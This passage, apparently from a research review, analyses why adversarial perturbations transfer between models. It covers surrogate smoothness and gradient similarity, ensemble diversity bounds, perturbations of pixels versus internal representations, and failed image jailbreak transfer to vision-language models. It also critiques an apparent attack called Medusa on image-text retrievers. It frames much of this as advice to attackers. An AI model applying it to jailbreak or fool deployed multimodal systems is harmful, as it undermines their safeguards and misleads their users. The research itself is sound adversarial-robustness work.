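If the surrogate's and target's gradients point the same way, a small step that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. But the gradient only predicts the effect of a small step. Over a distance ε, curvature can make that prediction wrong by up to about ½σε², so even perfectly aligned gradients predict the change in loss poorly if the loss curves sharply.

Zhang and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem that gives a minimum probability of transfer. This minimum decreases in proportion to

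$$\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

which is the distance between the two gradients after scaling each to length 1. It is 0 for parallel gradients and 1.41 for orthogonal ones. The theorem uses the least similar pair of gradients anywhere in the data. Since gradients of different image classifiers are often almost orthogonal, the guaranteed minimum is probably zero for most real pairs.

Networks trained on weak adversarial examples make better surrogates than ordinary networks, but networks trained on strong ones make worse surrogates. Smoothness and gradient similarity together explain this better than either does alone. Zhang and colleagues found that as adversarial training gets stronger, the model becomes smoother but its gradients become less similar to the target's. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity only when the training is weak. They suggest that similarity falls because adversarial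 examples lie outside the distribution of ordinary pictures, so the surrogate and the target no longer learn from the same data.

To test this explanation, they altered training data in four common ways, such as mixing pictures together or cutting pieces out of them. All four reduced gradient similarity and made the surrogates worse for transfer. The alterations that produced the most accurate surrogates gave the worst transfer. Methods that smooth the loss without changing the data worked better. The best surrogates came from combining a penalty on input gradients, which improved smoothness, with sharpness-aware minimisation, which improved similarity.

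All these changes happen during surrogate training, before the attacker computes any perturbation. A penalty on δ can only steer the attack towards an image near x where the loss happens to be flatter or the gradients agree. It cannot make the models smoother or their gradients more alike in general. The penalty also measures agreement between surrogates, whereas the theorem concerns agreement with the target. Agreement between surrogates is a good guide to agreement with the target only if the target resembles them.

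### Should the surrogates differ or agree?

An attacker seems to want two incompatible things, surrogates that differ and surrogates whose gradients agree. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* recommends diversity, on the basis of an exact decomposition. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and let f be the score that a randomly chosen model gives the perturbed picture. For squared error, the average loss over all models is

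$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where f̄ is the average score. In this version the attacker wants the loss to be high. The paper calls the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. It advises attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, while acknowledging that they cannot maximise both terms at once.

However, a high diversity term does not always mean good transfer. In this example, the correct label is +1, and a model makes a mistake if its score is negative.

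| Scores across the models | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| half −1, half +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| half −1, half +3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The last row has the same loss as the first, although half the models still give the correct label. Under squared error, a score of +3 is a large error because it overshoots +1. The paper proves a similar decomposition for a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which suits classifiers better.

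Its other results concern the number of surrogates. A perturbation falls short of the most transferable one within the budget by at most twice the largest gap between the average loss on the surrogates and the average loss over all models. For standard fully connected networks, the paper also bounds a measure of how easily perturbations can fit the specific surrogates used. That bound is proportional to 1/√N for N surrogates, so going from four to 20 reduces it by a factor of about 2.2. But the analysis assumes that surrogates and targets come from the same population, so it has no counterpart to D.

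*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* does include D and also recommends diverse surrogates. Part of its argument uses a third version of D, based on the χ² divergence. For a single perturbation, this version equals Δ²/V, where Δ is the difference in average loss between targets and surrogates, and V is the variance of the loss across surrogates. It falls as the surrogates become more varied.

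The constants in the bound cancel this advantage, at least in the simplest case. If only one perturbation matters and r equals its loss on the surrogates, the smallest allowed value of c₂ makes the bound on the gap

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{c_1 V} + \frac{c_1 V}{4}$$

The best choice of c₁ is 2|Δ|/V, which makes the sum |Δ| whatever the variance. More varied surrogates therefore help only if they reduce Δ itself, for instance by including a kind of model that was previously missing.

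Variety also makes agreement on a particular δ more informative, because the surrogates usually disagree, as the third surrogate in the linear example showed. This benefit is closer to the reasoning behind IRM. The attacker can therefore want both variety and agreement, provided that very different models can agree on some δ that is still strong enough to fool them.

The literature sometimes confuses similarity among surrogates with similarity between a surrogate and the target. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* summarises earlier bounds as showing that less similar gradients improve transfer, but in the theorem that Zhang and colleagues adapt, greater similarity between surrogate and target gives a stronger guarantee. Surrogates that differ from one another may help because together they cover more possible targets, although a surrogate is worse the less it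 resembles the target.

### Perturbing pixels and perturbing representations

Whether models share a weakness also depends on where one looks for it. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that two networks can have exactly the same weaknesses in their inputs and almost none in common in their internal representations. Suppose a network turns a picture x into a representation φ(x) with H entries, and its output is the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second network uses transformed representations and compensates in its weights:

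$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot \big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

where Q is any invertible matrix. The networks give the same output for every picture, so every change to the pixels has the same effect on both. Now add a vector u directly to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · u and the second's by w · Qu, which can be quite different.

If Q is a random rotation, the result depends only on H. The strongest u for the first network points along w. Its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is √(2/(πH)). For a representation with 512 entries, that is about 3.5%. The probability that the second network receives at least a fifth of the effect, in either direction, is less than one in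 10,000.

Gupta and colleagues then tested real image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. For 20 pictures of one class, they computed a single perturbation meant to make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They added it either to the pixels or to the output of one of four internal layers.

Pixel perturbations worked about as well on unseen copies as on the networks used to compute them, or slightly worse. Perturbations of the representations fooled the networks used to compute them but rarely any others. Perturbations at the earliest layer tested were a partial exception, perhaps because the copies' representations have not yet diverged much there.

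Adding more networks to the attack, up to seven, did not help. A simple geometric example suggests why. Suppose the seven networks have output weights of length 1 that are all at right angles to one another. A vector u of length 1 that points along their sum changes every output by 1/√7, or 38% of the largest possible change. An eighth network whose weights are at right angles to all seven does not respond to u at all, so u's equal effect on the seven does not help predict its effect on the eighth.

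These experiments probably make pixel perturbations look more transferable than they usually are. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget allows changes of 64 steps out of 255, compared with 8 or 16 in most of the literature. A perturbation that large could contain visible features of the other class. The contrast with the internal layers still matters, because larger budgets there improved success on the networks under attack but not on the others.

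### What this means for a penalty on embeddings

These results concern Medusa's penalty on embedding gradients. They do not imply that its perturbations will fail to transfer, because Medusa changes the pixels. The penalty depends on each model's coordinates, so it can be large even for the two networks in the proof, which respond identically to every change in the pixels. The seven networks above show the opposite error, in which agreement inside the models does not indicate how a new model will respond.

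Perturbations of internal representations transferred between models that used similar coordinates. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved several versions along the way. Perturbations computed on one version often worked equally well on the others. For the same input, the average cosine similarity between two versions' representations was above 0.9. Between independently developed models it was below 0.05, and perturbations almost never transferred.

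A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated the two groups less clearly. CKA compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another, so rotating one model's representations does not change the score. Fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, but so did some pairs of independent models. Two models can therefore arrange inputs in nearly the same way without sharing the coordinates that this kind of transfer requires. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* reached a similar conclusion for image-text models, whose embeddings matched well only after a rotation.

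An embedding penalty is most meaningful when the surrogates are fine-tuned versions of one model, because their embedding coordinates then match. But such surrogates are also the least varied, so their agreement reveals little about an unrelated target. Varied surrogates would reveal more, but the penalty cannot compare their embeddings properly unless the attacker aligns them first. A penalty on pixel gradients does not need this alignment because all models receive the same pixels.

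### Strong transfer between related encoders, little elsewhere

Even image perturbations do not always transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 models that respond to images with text. They found little or no transfer, even from perturbations optimised against ensembles, except between very closely related versions of a model.

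Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by treating the image as a perturbation of the language model's representation. In these systems, a small module converts image features into a form the language model can use, and the converted features differed greatly between systems. When the team perturbed the converted features directly, bypassing the image encoder and the module, the perturbations transferred again. The team infers that the language models themselves are fairly well aligned with each other.

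The explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the proof. Every system still receives the same pixels, and the proof implies that pixel changes transfer perfectly between systems that compute the same function. The failures therefore mean that the systems respond differently to perturbed pictures. One reason could be that their conversion modules differ. Another could be the demanding goal, because making a system produce a particular kind of text resembles a targeted attack, which transfers less often than an untargeted one.

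The results for CLIP-type encoders are much more favourable to an attacker. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, the same attack on LLaVA was nearly three times as successful when the surrogate was the type of image encoder LLaVA uses as when it came from a different family.

Medusa's retrievers and surrogates are also related, because all are image-text models trained for a similar task. Using the same surrogates to attack retrievers trained for a different task would show how much of Medusa's transfer depends on this similarity.
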